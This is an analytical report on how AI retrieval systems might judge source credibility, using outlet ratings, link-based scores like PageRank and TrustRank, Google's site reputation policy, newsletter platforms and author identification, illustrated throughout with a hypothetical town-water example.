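Outlets with the same NewsGuard rating differed greatly in accuracy. NewsBusters was rated credible, but 32 of its 79 articles were inaccurate. Bipartisan Report and Palmer Report were both rated not credible, but 12 of Bipartisan Report's 76 articles were inaccurate, compared with 47 of Palmer Report's 63. A system that guessed the more common result for each outlet would have classified 80% of all 706 articles with a credibility label correctly, including those from CNN and NPR, compared with 73% for a system that called every article accurate. The 80% is inflated because the system would be tested on the same articles it used to learn each outlet's record. Still, the result suggests that part of the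 problem lies in reducing outlets to two categories, and that a publisher's track record could be more useful than its rating.

### Why agreement and prediction come apart

If 76% of one outlet's articles are accurate and 68% of another's are, competent raters could all agree that the first outlet is more accurate. A reader with one article from each would still know very little about which to believe. A publisher's rating averages over many articles, but a retrieval system has to judge one article at a time.

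The range of outlets also matters. Lin and colleagues' list runs from Reuters to Natural News, which scores 0.00, and raters easily agree about outlets that far apart. Park and colleagues compared mostly partisan political sites. A rating is likely to be much more useful for choosing between Reuters and Natural News than between two of those sites, and Park and colleagues' result gives no reason to treat Reuters and Natural News as equally credible. But Lin and colleagues warn that domain ratings assume every article on a site has the same quality, which is "rarely (and perhaps never) the case".

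Software that learns from publishers' reputations can have the same weakness. Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018), in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, trained a classifier on about 20,000 articles from eight sources. Each article's label (trusted, satire, hoax or propaganda) came from its publisher's reputation. On articles from other websites, labelled the same way, the classifier scored 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

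Torabi Asr and Taboada then tested the classifier on individually fact-checked articles. On 1,380 articles about the 2016 US election that BuzzFeed had assessed, its most common label was "hoax" for true and false articles alike. It did better on 145 articles about varied subjects from the fact-checking site Snopes, where it applied "hoax" or "propaganda" more often to the false ones. They think the classifier relied heavily on topic, which helps less when all the articles are about the same subject. The election test is closer to a retrieval system's task, because pages that answer the same question usually share a topic.

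Park and colleagues trained a classifier on labels for individual articles and got 75% accuracy, while an earlier version trained on outlet labels had reached 88%. They suggest that recognising an outlet's style is easier than telling its true stories from its false ones. The classifier only counted words. A current language model that checks an article's claims has better evidence to work with, but it could still rely on recognising the publisher.

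Well-rated outlets can also mislead without publishing anything false. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimates how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines affected US users' intentions to get vaccinated. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about vaccines had 46 times the total effect of stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. Flagged stories did more harm per view, but far fewer people saw them. One of the most viewed unflagged stories was a *Chicago Tribune* report on a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. The death was real, but the headline suggested that the vaccine caused it, which nobody had established.

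The study measured persuasion on Facebook, and a retrieval system could behave differently, for instance by showing such a report alongside safety data. Weighting the report by its publisher alone would not help, because the *Tribune* scores well on most of the ratings that Lin and colleagues collected.

### The cost of acting on a rating

If 60% of a low-rated outlet's articles are accurate, a system that excludes the outlet discards three accurate articles for every two inaccurate ones. In Park and colleagues' sample, the ratio was worse, at about two to one.

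That can still be a good trade if errors are costly. Let *h* be the harm from one inaccurate article divided by the benefit of one accurate article. If nothing replaces the excluded pages, exclusion pays when

0.4 × *h* > 0.6, or *h* > 1.5

*h* is probably far above 1.5 for a question about drug doses, but it may be lower for one about what a town council discussed.

In practice, other pages usually replace the excluded ones, and these contain errors too. At the rates Park and colleagues found, replacing 100 articles from poorly rated outlets with 100 from well-rated ones would reduce the number of inaccurate articles by only about eight. The loss of information may also be small because, as Lin and colleagues point out, low-rated sites often reprint stories from better sources such as the Associated Press, and a system can get those stories elsewhere. But it can't replace original material.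 If a poorly rated local site were the only place to publish the hydrologist's analysis of the town's water, excluding the site would remove the dissent from the answer.

Reranking loses less, because a doubtful page can still reach the model if it is relevant enough. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their source weights on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to contain false or misleading medical claims. They ran ten queries and compared the top five results with and without the weights, giving 50 results per method.

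The weights raised the share of relevant results from 0.48 to 0.72 (24 results to 36), but lowered the share of harmful results only from 0.32 to 0.28 (16 to 14). They reduced the number of harmful documents for four queries, made no difference for four and increased it for two. The researchers suggest that in those two, the weights pushed down harmless documents from low-rated sources, which let harmful ones rise.

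The larger improvement is not evidence of greater accuracy. Documents counted as relevant if they matched the query's topic, and a source weight contains no information about topic. The gain probably arose because relevant documents in this collection tended to come from highly weighted types of source. The method removed only two of the 16 harmful documents, even though they were unusually easy targets. All of them were honestly labeled as user-generated or AI-generated text, which are among the lowest-weighted types, and a false label would have let them avoid the penalty.

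The researchers call their results exploratory, and ten queries are too few to support firm conclusions. They weighted types of source rather than individual publishers, and they measured which documents the system retrieved without having a model write answers. The experiment therefore does not show whether publisher ratings make answers more accurate. It does show that a ranking can score better on a standard measure while still containing most of the harmful pages.

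### Sites without a rating

Many search results come from sites that nobody has rated. NewsGuard's *Global Leader in Information Reliability* reports coverage of more than 35,000 sources, which account for over 95% of engagement. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combines existing lists into ratings for 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries. Both cover most of what people read, but AI search engines tend to cite less-visited sites than traditional search engines do. A narrow question, such as one about a town's water, may lead to pages that almost nobody has read.

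A system has to give such pages some weight. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon assigned 0.35 to sources of unknown type and 0.50 to blogs. Under their scheme, the hydrologist's newsletter would score higher if the software recognised it as a blog than if it could not classify it. A low default protects against sites created to deceive, but it also treats a lack of information as evidence against the writer.

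*A data-driven approach to supporting fact-checking and mitigating misinformation and disinformation* (2026) describes a model that learns from experts' ratings of some sites to predict how they would rate others. The model was moderately accurate on its main test, and measures based on links from other sites contributed most to its predictions. These measures are of limited use for a new site, because few others have had time to link to it.

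*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a system that judges a site by its articles. The researchers collected 25,141 articles from 300 domains that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. The system is not given the domains' names. It searches Google for evidence about each article, and a language model uses the results to label the article factual, mixed or misleading. A decision tree, which classifies by applying a series of simple tests, then predicts the domain's factuality rating from the share of its articles with each label.

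Recent articles count for more, according to this formula:

weight = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

If the newest article is from 2026, articles from that year have a weight of 1, those from 2025 a weight of 1/2 and those from 2024 a weight of 1/3. A site with ten misleading articles from 2024 and ten factual ones from 2026 would count as 75% factual rather than the unweighted 50%. A site's rating can thus recover after a bad period or fall after a good one.

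The system classified 90% of domains correctly on a five-level factuality scale without the time weights and 95% with them. An earlier method classified 85% correctly on the same data, and most of its errors were on 30 sites that appeared after the language model's release. Eldifrawi and colleagues say the earlier method made those errors because it relied on information about a site that was already in the model.

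These figures measure agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check, so they include any errors in its ratings. They are also consistent with Park and colleagues' much weaker result, because predicting an outlet's rating from many articles is easier than predicting one article from the outlet's rating. The domains in this study had an average of 84 articles each. A newsletter with six posts has far fewer to average, and if all six are from the same year, the time weights make no difference.

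A rating built this way is easy to look up once it exists, and it could help with articles whose claims nobody can check yet. But to rate the hydrologist's newsletter, the system would first have to check the posts one by one, including the post it had retrieved about the town's water.

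## What have search engines learned from ranking whole sites?

Web search engines had to decide which sites to favour long before language models began to answer from search results. They could not check the claims on billions of pages, so they looked for signs of reputation that a computer could count. Links proved especially useful because a person who links to a page usually thinks it is worth reading, which makes a link somewhat like a citation.

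### PageRank and TrustRank

Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, turned this idea into PageRank in 1998. Each page divides its own score equally among the pages it links to, so a link is worth more when it comes from a high-scoring page with few other links:

score = (1 − *d*) / *N* + *d* × sum over linking pages of (linking page's score / number of links on it)

*N* is the number of pages, and *d* is usually 0.85. The formula describes an imaginary reader who follows a random link 85% of the time and jumps to a random page the other 15%. A page's score is the share of time the reader spends there.

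Suppose the newspaper's story about the town's water links to the utility's notice and the hydrologist's post. The hydrologist's post links to the notice, and the notice links to the story. If these are the only three pages, their scores are:

newspaper = 0.05 + 0.85 × utility = 0.39

hydrologist = 0.05 + 0.85 × newspaper / 2 = 0.21

utility = 0.05 + 0.85 × (newspaper / 2 + hydrologist) = 0.40

The newspaper and the hydrologist have one incoming link each, but the newspaper scores nearly twice as high. Its link comes from the utility, which links to nothing else, while the hydrologist's comes from the newspaper, which splits its score between two links. The hydrologist's post disputes the utility's notice, but its link still raises the utility's score because PageRank treats a critic's link as an endorsement.

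Spammers soon learned to build thousands of pages that link to one another. In 2004 Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed a defence called TrustRank. People first examine a small number of sites and choose good ones as seeds. The calculation is then the same as PageRank's, except that the imaginary reader's random jumps always land on a seed. If the utility is the only seed, it scores 0.45, the newspaper 0.38 and the hydrologist 0.16. Trust decreases with distance from the seed, and the hydrologist is two links away.

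A page scores zero if no chain of links connects it to a seed. That stops an isolated spam network, but the anonymous writer's post would also score zero if nobody had linked to it, whether or not its warning was correct.

### Links between news sites

Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, tested whether links can predict the reliability of news outlets. They mapped the links among 17,057 English-language news sites, using 103 million articles from four Augusts between 2019 and 2022. They gave sites a label of 1 if existing lists called them reliable, −1 if the lists called them unreliable or mixed, and 0 if they had no label. One of their better methods then passes these labels along the links:

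site's score = its own label + γ × sum over linking sites of (linking site's score × share of its links that go to this site)

The setting γ controls how far a label's influence spreads. The best results came from values below 0.5, which means a site's near neighbours were the most informative.

The researchers compared their scores with NewsGuard's for 85 sites. Their headline rank correlation of 0.80 comes from a test in which the method already had the labels of the sites it was scoring. When they withheld those labels, the correlation fell to 0.67. PageRank, which uses no labels, reached 0.54. So links carry information about reliability, and knowing which sites are good or bad adds to it. Incoming links were more useful than outgoing ones. A method that judged sites by where their links led reached only 0.30 without the labels.

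These results are weak evidence about obscure sites. The researchers had collected labels for 2,446 reliable sites and 1,425 unreliable ones, not counting those with mixed records. Their map of links included 1,630 of the reliable sites but only 166 of the unreliable ones. An automatic rating would be most useful for the missing sites. Burdisso and colleagues suggest giving a site outside the map a score of 0, to mean "unknown", although in their tests a score of 0 counted as unreliable.

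The formula can also penalise writers when unreliable sites link to them, which they can't control. Suppose a reliable newspaper with a score of 1 sends 10% of its links to the hydrologist's site, and a conspiracy site with a score of −1 sends 20%. If γ is 0.4 and no other site links there, the hydrologist's score is 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.04, which the method classifies as unreliable.

Besides link-based scores, Google researchers have proposed Knowledge-Based Trust, which scores a site by the accuracy of the facts on its pages.

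### What Google's raters assess

Google pays raters to grade search results, and its guidelines cover the page, the site and the content creator. Raters judge a page by its purpose, the harm it could cause, the accuracy of its title, and the effort, originality and skill in its main content. For the site and the creator, they look up who is responsible for the content and what others say about them, according to Zyppy's *Introducing the Google Page Quality Rating Scorecard*, a search marketer's summary of the process. They also assess experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, which Google calls E-E-A-T.

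In its guidelines for raters, Google (2025) lists a mildly negative reputation for either the website or the content creator as one sign of a low-quality page, and too little information about either as another. A later update left the guidance to raters unchanged, and Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* describes the update as minor.

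Raters' scores do not directly set rankings (Google, 2023). Google explains elsewhere that raters often compare the current search engine's results with those of a version under test. Their scores help the company measure whether a change is an improvement. The scores can still affect rankings indirectly. Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)* notes that Google also uses them as good and bad examples for its algorithms.

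The guidelines therefore describe what Google wants its systems to reward, which may differ from what the systems can measure. A person can look up a hydrologist's reputation in a few minutes, but doing this automatically for every author on the web is much harder. Google abandoned Google Authorship, its scheme for connecting pages to their writers, in 2014.

### Signals that cover a whole site

Few other pages link to a new page, so the site's record may be the best available guide to the page's quality. Google has confirmed that its rankings use such information. Its *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warns that parts of a site may lose traffic if they "no longer benefit from site-wide signals". Google says it tries to identify sections that are independent of, or very different from, a site's main content and to rank them as if they were separate sites.

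Notes from an interview with the Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim, which were an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case over Google Search, describe PageRank as a measure of distance from a known good source and as one input to a quality score. This description is closer to TrustRank than to the original PageRank formula.

### Renting a reputation

When a site's reputation helps every page on it rank higher, the site can sell that advantage to outside companies. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining site reputation abuse*, gives the example of a payday loan comparison that an outside company places on a university or news domain. The page ranks well because of the host's reputation, regardless of the page's own quality. Marketers call this parasite SEO (search engine optimisation). One practitioner estimated in 2024 that a placement cost from $600 to more than $2,000, depending on the host's authority.

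Google announced a policy against the practice in March 2024 and began enforcing it in May. Coupon sections on the sites of CNN, *USA Today*, *Fortune* and the *Los Angeles Times* stopped ranking. *Forbes* and the *Wall Street Journal* had already blocked theirs from search. Google relied on human reviewers and held back an automated version because it wanted to be very careful, Rijo reports. Reviewers can consider whether a section matches the rest of the site, who its stated authors are, and whether near-identical pages appear elsewhere.

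Some publishers argued that they were involved in producing the content. Google rejected that defence in November 2024, writing that "no amount of first-party involvement" changes the third-party nature of such pages. But it allows freelance articles, wire stories, forums and opinion columns, and acts only when a host publishes outside content to exploit its own ranking. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025) reported that enforcement had spread to Europe by January 2025.

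Google justifies the policy in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, arguing that the practice deceives people and leads both users and ranking systems to treat a scammer as a trusted site. It adds that paid placements push out smaller sites that rely on their own work to compete.

Publishers reply that these are ordinary commercial deals that pay for journalism. News Media Europe's *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) describes a struggling local newspaper that hosts a brand's content to fund its reporting, and calls Google's enforcement opaque. But the trade group also describes the newspaper as trying to "monetise its reputation", which concedes much of Google's factual claim. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a publisher may sell that reputation. The sums can be large; PPC Land cites an estimate by the marketer Lars Lofgren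 that one such operation, Forbes Marketplace, made $300 million to $400 million a year.

### The European inquiry

On November 13, 2025, the European Commission opened formal proceedings to determine whether Google was unfairly demoting publishers for hosting content from commercial partners, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. It acted under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest online platforms, after complaints from publishers and the German media company ActMeraki. Google answered that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim.

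On August 30, 2026, penalties under Google's site reputation policy stopped affecting searches in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), according to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Google may instead separate the offending section from its host site, so that over time the section ranks on its own. Penalties continue elsewhere, so the same page can rank differently in Germany and the United States.

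The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a Commission spokesman who welcomed the change and said the Commission would monitor whether it complied with the law. The statement did not close the case, and a breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

*Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), by the US think tank ITIF, criticizes the Commission and warns that low-quality content will now benefit more easily from reputable sites' rankings in Europe. Whether it does depends on how well Google's replacement for the penalties works. *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026) points out that a penalty pushes a page below its natural position, while separation only removes the advantage the page got from its host. If Google separates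 sections reliably, a paid placement gains little under either approach. But Google says only that it "may" separate them, and gives no timetable.

### From ten links to one answer

The lesson AI retrieval can most easily use is to score hosted content separately from the site that hosts it. Suppose a company that sells water filters pays the town's newspaper to host an article calling the water unsafe, and the article has a similarity of 0.80 to the user's question. Multiplied by Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's weight of 0.75 for established news, this gives a score of 0.60, and the article outranks a government page that scores 0.54. If the system instead applies their weight of 0.35 for unknown sources, the article's score falls to 0.28. The newspaper's own reporting keeps its weight, and the system does not have to decide whether the deal was improper.

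Google's concern with the host's purpose is less useful for judging credibility, because a newspaper's honest reasons for publishing an article don't make it more accurate. An AI system needs to identify who is responsible for the text, even when Google allows the content. When a local site carries an Associated Press story, the agency's record is a better guide to the story's accuracy than the local site's.

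Google's use of raters suggests another role for publisher ratings. A developer could leave NewsGuard's scores out of the ranking and use them to test it, by checking whether a change brings up more pages from well-rated sites. The ranking would then not automatically penalise an unrated newsletter. The newsletter could still rank lower over time if the developer kept only the changes that favoured rated sites, so the test would also need questions whose best sources have no rating.

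Link scores are harder to carry over to AI systems, because a search engine only has to put pages in order. PageRank scores of 0.40 for the utility and 0.21 for the hydrologist don't mean that the utility is twice as likely to be right. The correlation of 0.67 in the news study likewise measures only how well the method ranks outlets. Neither method provides the accuracy rates that an AI system needs when two pages contradict each other.

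Mistakes also have different consequences in search and in AI answers. A search user sees ten links with their addresses, and can skip one or open another. An AI system writes one answer, so the filter company's claim could appear in it with a citation to the newspaper and no sign that anyone paid for it. But a language model reads the pages, which PageRank does not, and can detect a sponsorship label or a missing source.

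A small change in rank can also matter more in an AI system than on a results page. If the hydrologist's post drops from second place to fourth on a results page, the reader can still see that someone disputes the notice. But if an AI system passes only the top three pages to its model, the same drop keeps the hydrologist's objection out of the answer.

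## What happens when one platform hosts many independent writers?

Independent writers produce nearly everything on Substack and Medium, so a credibility score for the whole domain doesn't describe any one writer. This differs from a newspaper that hosts a few outside articles but still produces most of what appears on its domain. Before a retrieval system can score each writer separately, it has to work out which part of the web address identifies the writer.

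### Finding the publisher in an address

Newsletters and blogs use four common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Form of the address | What a rating for the domain covers |
|---|---|---|
| Subdomain on a platform | name.substack.com | One newsletter or all of them, depending on how the software divides the address |
| Path on a shared site | medium.com/@name | Every writer on Medium |
| Custom domain on a platform | the writer's own domain | One newsletter, with no sign of the host |
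| Self-hosted site | the writer's own domain | One newsletter |

Software often groups pages by registrable domain, the shortest part of an address that one party can register. Mozilla defines it as a public suffix, such as "com" or "co.uk", plus the label before it, where labels are the pieces of the name between dots. The registrable domain of www.example.com is therefore example.com, and that of www.example.co.uk is example.co.uk. A program that always kept only the last two labels would shorten the second address to co.uk and treat thousands of unrelated British companies as one site.

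No formula can find the suffix, because each registry sets its own rules. Volunteers therefore maintain the Public Suffix List, which browsers use mainly to stop one site from interfering with another's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in.

Some of the list's entries come from companies that give subdomains to customers who have no reason to trust one another. Mozilla developers confirm that Blogger's blogspot.com is one such entry, and github.io, where programmers publish personal sites, is another. A blog at name.blogspot.com is therefore its own registrable domain. The list gained a section for the website builder Wix in January 2026, according to the Cygwin software project's release notes, *Updated* (2026).

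A newsletter at name.substack.com would get its own rating if the software treated substack.com as a suffix. Otherwise, it would share a rating with every other newsletter under that domain. Two programs can also rate the same newsletter differently if they use different versions of the Public Suffix List, or if one uses only one of the list's sections.

A platform's absence from the Public Suffix List is weak evidence that one publisher controls all its subdomains, because hosts have to apply and some have reasons not to. An older copy of the application form, in Google's *mirroring publicsuffix/list*, warns companies that listing their main domain could break their own site's cookies and that undoing this could take a long time. That risk applies to any host that, like Substack, uses one domain for both its own site and its writers' newsletters. *Don’t add your domain to the Public Suffix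 List* (2025), a post by the email specialist Word to the Wise, adds that a listing might break the domain for email, "maybe forever".

The list covers only domain names, so it can't separate writers on Medium whose names are in the URL path. A developer could instead write a rule for each large platform, such as identifying writers by the first label of the domain name on Substack and by the text after the @ sign on Medium.

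Custom domains create the opposite problem by making the shared host harder to see. The journalist Matt Taibbi publishes Racket News at its own address, and only the foot of the page shows that Substack hosts it. NewsGuard's newsletter, Reality Check, also has its own domain, though one of its staff explains in Penn State's *Episode 403* that it is on Substack. A developer who blocked substack.com to avoid unedited writing would fail to block either newsletter, but would block writers who had not bought a domain. Software can often detect the host from a page's code, but knowing the host is little help in judging the writer.

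### One score for everyone

Suppose half the posts on a platform come from specialists who are right 90% of the time on yes/no questions, and half from frauds who are right 30% of the time. The platform's average is 60%. A system that uses this average for every post underrates the specialists and overrates the frauds.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters in the example of the town's water. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation, suppose the utility is right 90% of the time and says the water is safe, while one Substack writer says it is not:

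| Accuracy assigned to the Substack writer | Odds that the water is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, the platform's average | 9 / 1.5 = 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 90%, if the writer is a specialist | 9 / 9 = 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 30%, if the writer is a fraud | 9 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 21 to 1 | 95% |

If the system used the platform's average, it would be much too confident in the utility if the writer were the specialist, and not confident enough if the writer were the fraud. These accuracy figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a platform's writers differ widely in accuracy.

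A platform's average credibility depends on how much weight each writer gets. GNET (2022), a research network on extremism and technology, examined the 10,000 posts linking to substack.com that got the most engagement on Reddit, Twitter and Facebook between September 2021 and March 2022. A group of 100 fringe writers accounted for 17% of those posts. The researchers chose these writers because they had spread conspiracy theories, false claims or extremist material, so the group does not represent Substack as a whole. But an average weighted by engagement would give them far more influence than one that counted every newsletter once.

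Specialists publish under the shared domain. Caulfield's essay on checking sources, for example, is on a Substack subdomain. A single platform score would give that essay and an anti-vaccine newsletter the same weight on a question about source checking.

### Moving to a new address

A system that stores track records by domain can lose a writer's record when the writer changes domains. If a hydrologist has published 200 posts on a Substack subdomain and then moves to a self-hosted site, the system may treat them as a newcomer. A writer with a custom domain avoids this because they can keep the same address when they change hosts.

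The technology newsletter Platformer left Substack for Ghost, another newsletter host, in early 2024. Everything-PR's *The Substack Citation Index 2026* (2026), a ranking by a public-relations trade site, credits a newsletter's citations to the publication rather than to its host, so a move doesn't split the count. NewsGuard looks up ratings by domain, but says it watches for sites that change domains and applies the old rating to the new address. A retrieval system could do the same when an old address redirects to a new one or the writer announces the move on both sites. Matching writers by name alone would be risky, since two people can share a name.

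### Wikipedia's mixed rule

Under Wikipedia's policy, editors first consider who published a source. They largely reject self-published material, including newsletters and personal blogs, because anyone can start a website or claim to be an expert.

The policy makes an exception based on the author. Editors may use self-published work by an established expert on the subject if reliable, independent publications have published that person's work in the relevant field. The policy still advises caution because someone else will probably have published any information worth including.

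Whether editors can use a self-published source also depends on the claim. They must never use one for claims about a living person other than its author, even if the author is a well-known expert. Writers' statements about themselves are usually acceptable if they are uncontroversial and not unduly self-serving.

An editor would first look for independently published work by the hydrologist on drinking water. Papers on river flow might not be enough. If the hydrologist qualified, the editor could cite the post for what a benzene reading means, but not for an accusation that the utility's manager hid the reading. The anonymous writer would not qualify for the exception, because nobody could connect the post to earlier work.

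Editors also keep a list of sources that people repeatedly argue about. According to the encyclopedia article *Perennial sources list*, the list dates from 2018, its ratings come from public discussion, and it is neither a list of pre-approved sources nor a list of banned ones. Editors treat Medium and Substack posts as self-published and therefore generally unreliable, unless the author is a subject expert or is writing about themselves.

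The domain alone is not enough to judge an article's credibility when, as at *Forbes*, staff and outside contributors publish on the same site. Wikipedia's editors generally accept the staff articles but treat the contributors' as self-published. Beutler Ink's *Reliable Sources*, a commercial guide to Wikipedia, explains that contributor articles don't get the same fact-checking. A label beside the writer's name distinguishes the two, but software that checks only the domain would miss it. Google's policy on site reputation abuse targets a related problem, pages that exploit a host's ranking, but an honest contributor article can still lack an editor.

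Wikipedia's rule suits retrieval better than a platform score does, but a developer should not copy it unchanged. Someone who asks about tap water after a fire needs an answer that day and can't wait for independent coverage as an encyclopedia can. In a town with one newspaper, it is also less likely that anyone else has reported the hydrologist's point. The exception depends on earlier publication, so a treatment-plant operator with 30 years' experience and no articles would not qualify. Volunteers settle such cases by discussion, but a retrieval system would need to find the author's earlier work and judge its relevance automatically.

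### How raters handle newsletters

NewsGuard separates platforms from the publications on them. It classifies a site as a platform if the site mainly hosts material that users publish with little vetting, makes this clear to a typical reader, and publishes little of its own. Such a site gets a written description but no score out of 100. NewsGuard told the video platform BitChute in a March 2025 letter, which BitChute has published, that the platform would not get a score for this reason.

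Individual newsletters can get a credibility score. *NewsGuard Responds To Public* (Crovitz, 2024) is a letter from NewsGuard's co-chief executive to a newsletter that had criticised the company. Crovitz wrote that many one-person newsletters score as highly as the oldest news organisations, and that NewsGuard had rated Platformer while it was still on Substack. He gave no figures and was defending his company, but NewsGuard's published criteria do allow one-person publications to score highly.

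The standards fit small publications unevenly. A newsletter without advertising still gets the 7.5 points for labelling it. An anonymous newsletter that met every other standard would lose 17.5 points for not naming its owner, editor or writer, but its score of 82.5 would still rate as "generally credible". To earn the 12.5 points for corrections, a site more than a year old must normally publish at least one correction a year. A newspaper with thousands of articles will always have something to correct, but a careful writer with 30 posts a year may have no errors to correct and could lose the points as a result.

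Ad Fontes Media's *Substack is a Popular Publisher of News Content, and We’re Rating It* (2025) reports ratings for 35 individual Substacks. Eleven appeared on the company's December 2025 chart, and none was in the area for fact-based sources with minimal bias. The company says this is because much of their content is analysis and opinion. A developer who accepted only sources from that area would therefore exclude newsletters for arguing a case, even if their facts were correct.

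Most newsletters have no rating from either company. NewsGuard warns that a missing rating icon means only that it has not rated the site. A developer who imports its data should keep "platform" and "unrated" as separate labels, because software that converts a missing score to zero would rank an unknown hydrologist below a site that NewsGuard had found unreliable.

### How often AI systems cite newsletters

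The most specific figures come from marketing and public-relations firms, which have an interest in advising clients on how to appear in AI answers. Britopian, a marketing site, analysed 1.7 million prompts on subjects such as banking, travel, cars, fashion and business software. It counted 1,140 citations of Substack and 6,151 of Medium.

Britopian describes these as 0.07% and 0.36% of all citations, but the percentages match cit-ation counts divided by the number of prompts. AI answers usually cite several pages, so the true shares are probably lower. At 4.3 citations per answer, the average Zhang and colleagues found in their comparison of search engines, Substack's share would be about 0.016% and Medium's about 0.084%. Medium would still have more than five times as many citations as Substack. If Britopian identified newsletters by Substack's domain, it would have missed those with custom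 domains.

Britopian attributes the gap to Substack's paywalls, its emphasis on email and its many subdomains, but it didn't test these explanations. It also argues that newsletters succeed in AI answers mainly because their writers were already established journalists, but former reporters at major news organisations write only two of the five most cited newsletters. The other three come from a research company, a travel designer and a media entrepreneur.

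Between December 2025 and May 2026, Everything-PR put 60 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews on subjects that newsletters cover heavily, including technology strategy, AI and product management. It counted 4,847 citations of 213 newsletters. Stratechery, which covers technology companies' strategies, came first, followed by Platformer and Big Technology.

Everything-PR doesn't report what share of citations went to newsletters. Running 60 prompts once on five systems would produce 300 answers, which would mean about 16 newsletter citations per answer, so Everything-PR presumably ran the prompts repeatedly or counted mentions as well as links. Some prompts also made systems more likely to name individual writers, for example by asking for the most credible voice on Meta's policies. The ranking shows which newsletters did best on these questions, but not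 how common newsletters are in AI answers.

The two sets of figures are compatible, because newsletters could be almost absent from answers about cars and hotels and still matter on specialist subjects. A platform-wide penalty would then have little effect on most questions but a large effect on the few where a newsletter had the best information. Neither firm tested whether the cited posts were accurate.

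### Choosing a default

A retrieval system has to assign an unknown newsletter a default weight before it has any information about the writer. The case for a low default is that no editor had to approve the post, no corrections desk will handle complaints, and the writer can earn money from false claims without an employer who might object. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in *Substack generates at least $2.5 million in revenue from anti-vaccine newsletters* (2022) that five newsletters earned at least $2.5 million in a year, with 10% going to Substack. The platform's founders replied that they would "defend free expression" (Maher, 2022, *Substack accused of profiting from Covid-19 anti-vax misinformation*). That principle may justify hosting the newsletters without giving a retrieval system any reason to trust them.

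The case against a low default is that many newsletter writers bring expertise or professional habits from earlier jobs. Everything-PR's ten most cited newsletters include Platformer, whose author left the technology site The Verge, and Big Technology and Garbage Day, whose authors both came from BuzzFeed News. The list also includes a newsletter on product management by a former Airbnb product manager and one on engineering by a former Uber engineering manager. These writers keep their knowledge even though they no longer have an editor to catch mistakes. Frequent citation by AI systems doesn't prove that they are accurate, but it does show that a low default would affect sources these systems already use.

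A low default is reasonable for a writer the system knows nothing about, if evidence about the writer can quickly override it. One way to do this is partial pooling, which starts from a group's average and gives more weight to the writer's own record as it grows. This only helps if the system can identify the writer and author records are reliable enough to use.

The default could also depend on the claim, because editors check some claims better than others. A newspaper editor would probably insist on evidence before printing that the utility's manager had hidden a test result, and a lawyer might read the story too. The same editor may know less than the hydrologist about whether a benzene reading makes water unsafe to drink. The lack of an editor is therefore a stronger reason to discount the accusation than to discount the claim about benzene.

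## Can individual authors be rated?

To score an author, a retrieval system has to establish who wrote a text, link the text to the person's other work across the web, and measure how accurate that work has been on the same subject. For the post about the town's water, that means confirming that the hydrologist wrote it, finding their papers and earlier posts, and checking how accurate those were about drinking water. A mistake at any step can give the hydrologist a score based on someone else's work or on work about another subject.

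### Google Authorship

Google planned an author score long before language models searched the web. *Agent rank* (Minogue and Tucker, 2009), a patent that Google applied for in 2005, proposed that writers sign their work with a private cryptographic key. Software could then collect everything signed with one key and calculate a score for the signer, using PageRank to rank people instead of pages.

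The design would solve several problems that domain ratings create. A columnist's signature can stay with a column when it appears on other sites, so columnists who change hosts keep their scores. Signers can sign an article without signing the advertisements beside it, and can have a different score for each subject. The patent's example is an entertainment magazine with a high score for celebrity news and a low one for medical advice. But links measure how much attention a writer's work gets, which is a weak guide to whether the writer is right.

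The version that Google launched in June 2011 used ordinary web tags instead of signatures, so a site could link an article to a page about its author. Hansson (2011), in *Authorship markup and web search*, wrote that Google wanted to help people find work by great authors and was looking at using the tags in ranking. Google's *Set up authorship using just your email address* (2011) said that writers who linked their work could have their photographs shown beside it in search results. Writers identified themselves through profiles on Google+, the company's new social network. Search Engine Land complained in *Google Authorship Rich Snippets* that the scheme had turned into a promotion for Google+.

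Google dropped Authorship in August 2014. In *It's Over*, Traphagen (2014) reports two reasons given by Google's John Mueller: too few writers and sites took part, and searchers behaved much the same whether or not results showed an author. The second reason matters little here, because a retrieval system can use author information without displaying it. Google's click data also didn't show whether author scores could make results more accurate.

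Low participation is a more serious problem. Traphagen describes a study of 500 authors at 150 major media sites, in which 48% had no Google+ profile, 22% had a profile with no link to the site they wrote for, and only 30% had made the link. Of 20 sites examined in detail, 13 had tried to add the tags, and ten of those had made errors. Google tried to fill the gaps by guessing who had written what, and once credited Truman Capote with a *New York Times* article 28 years after his death. The sites studied were mostly professional outlets, and Google rewarded participation with a photograph in its results. A retrieval system that offered writers no visible reward would probably get even less cooperation.

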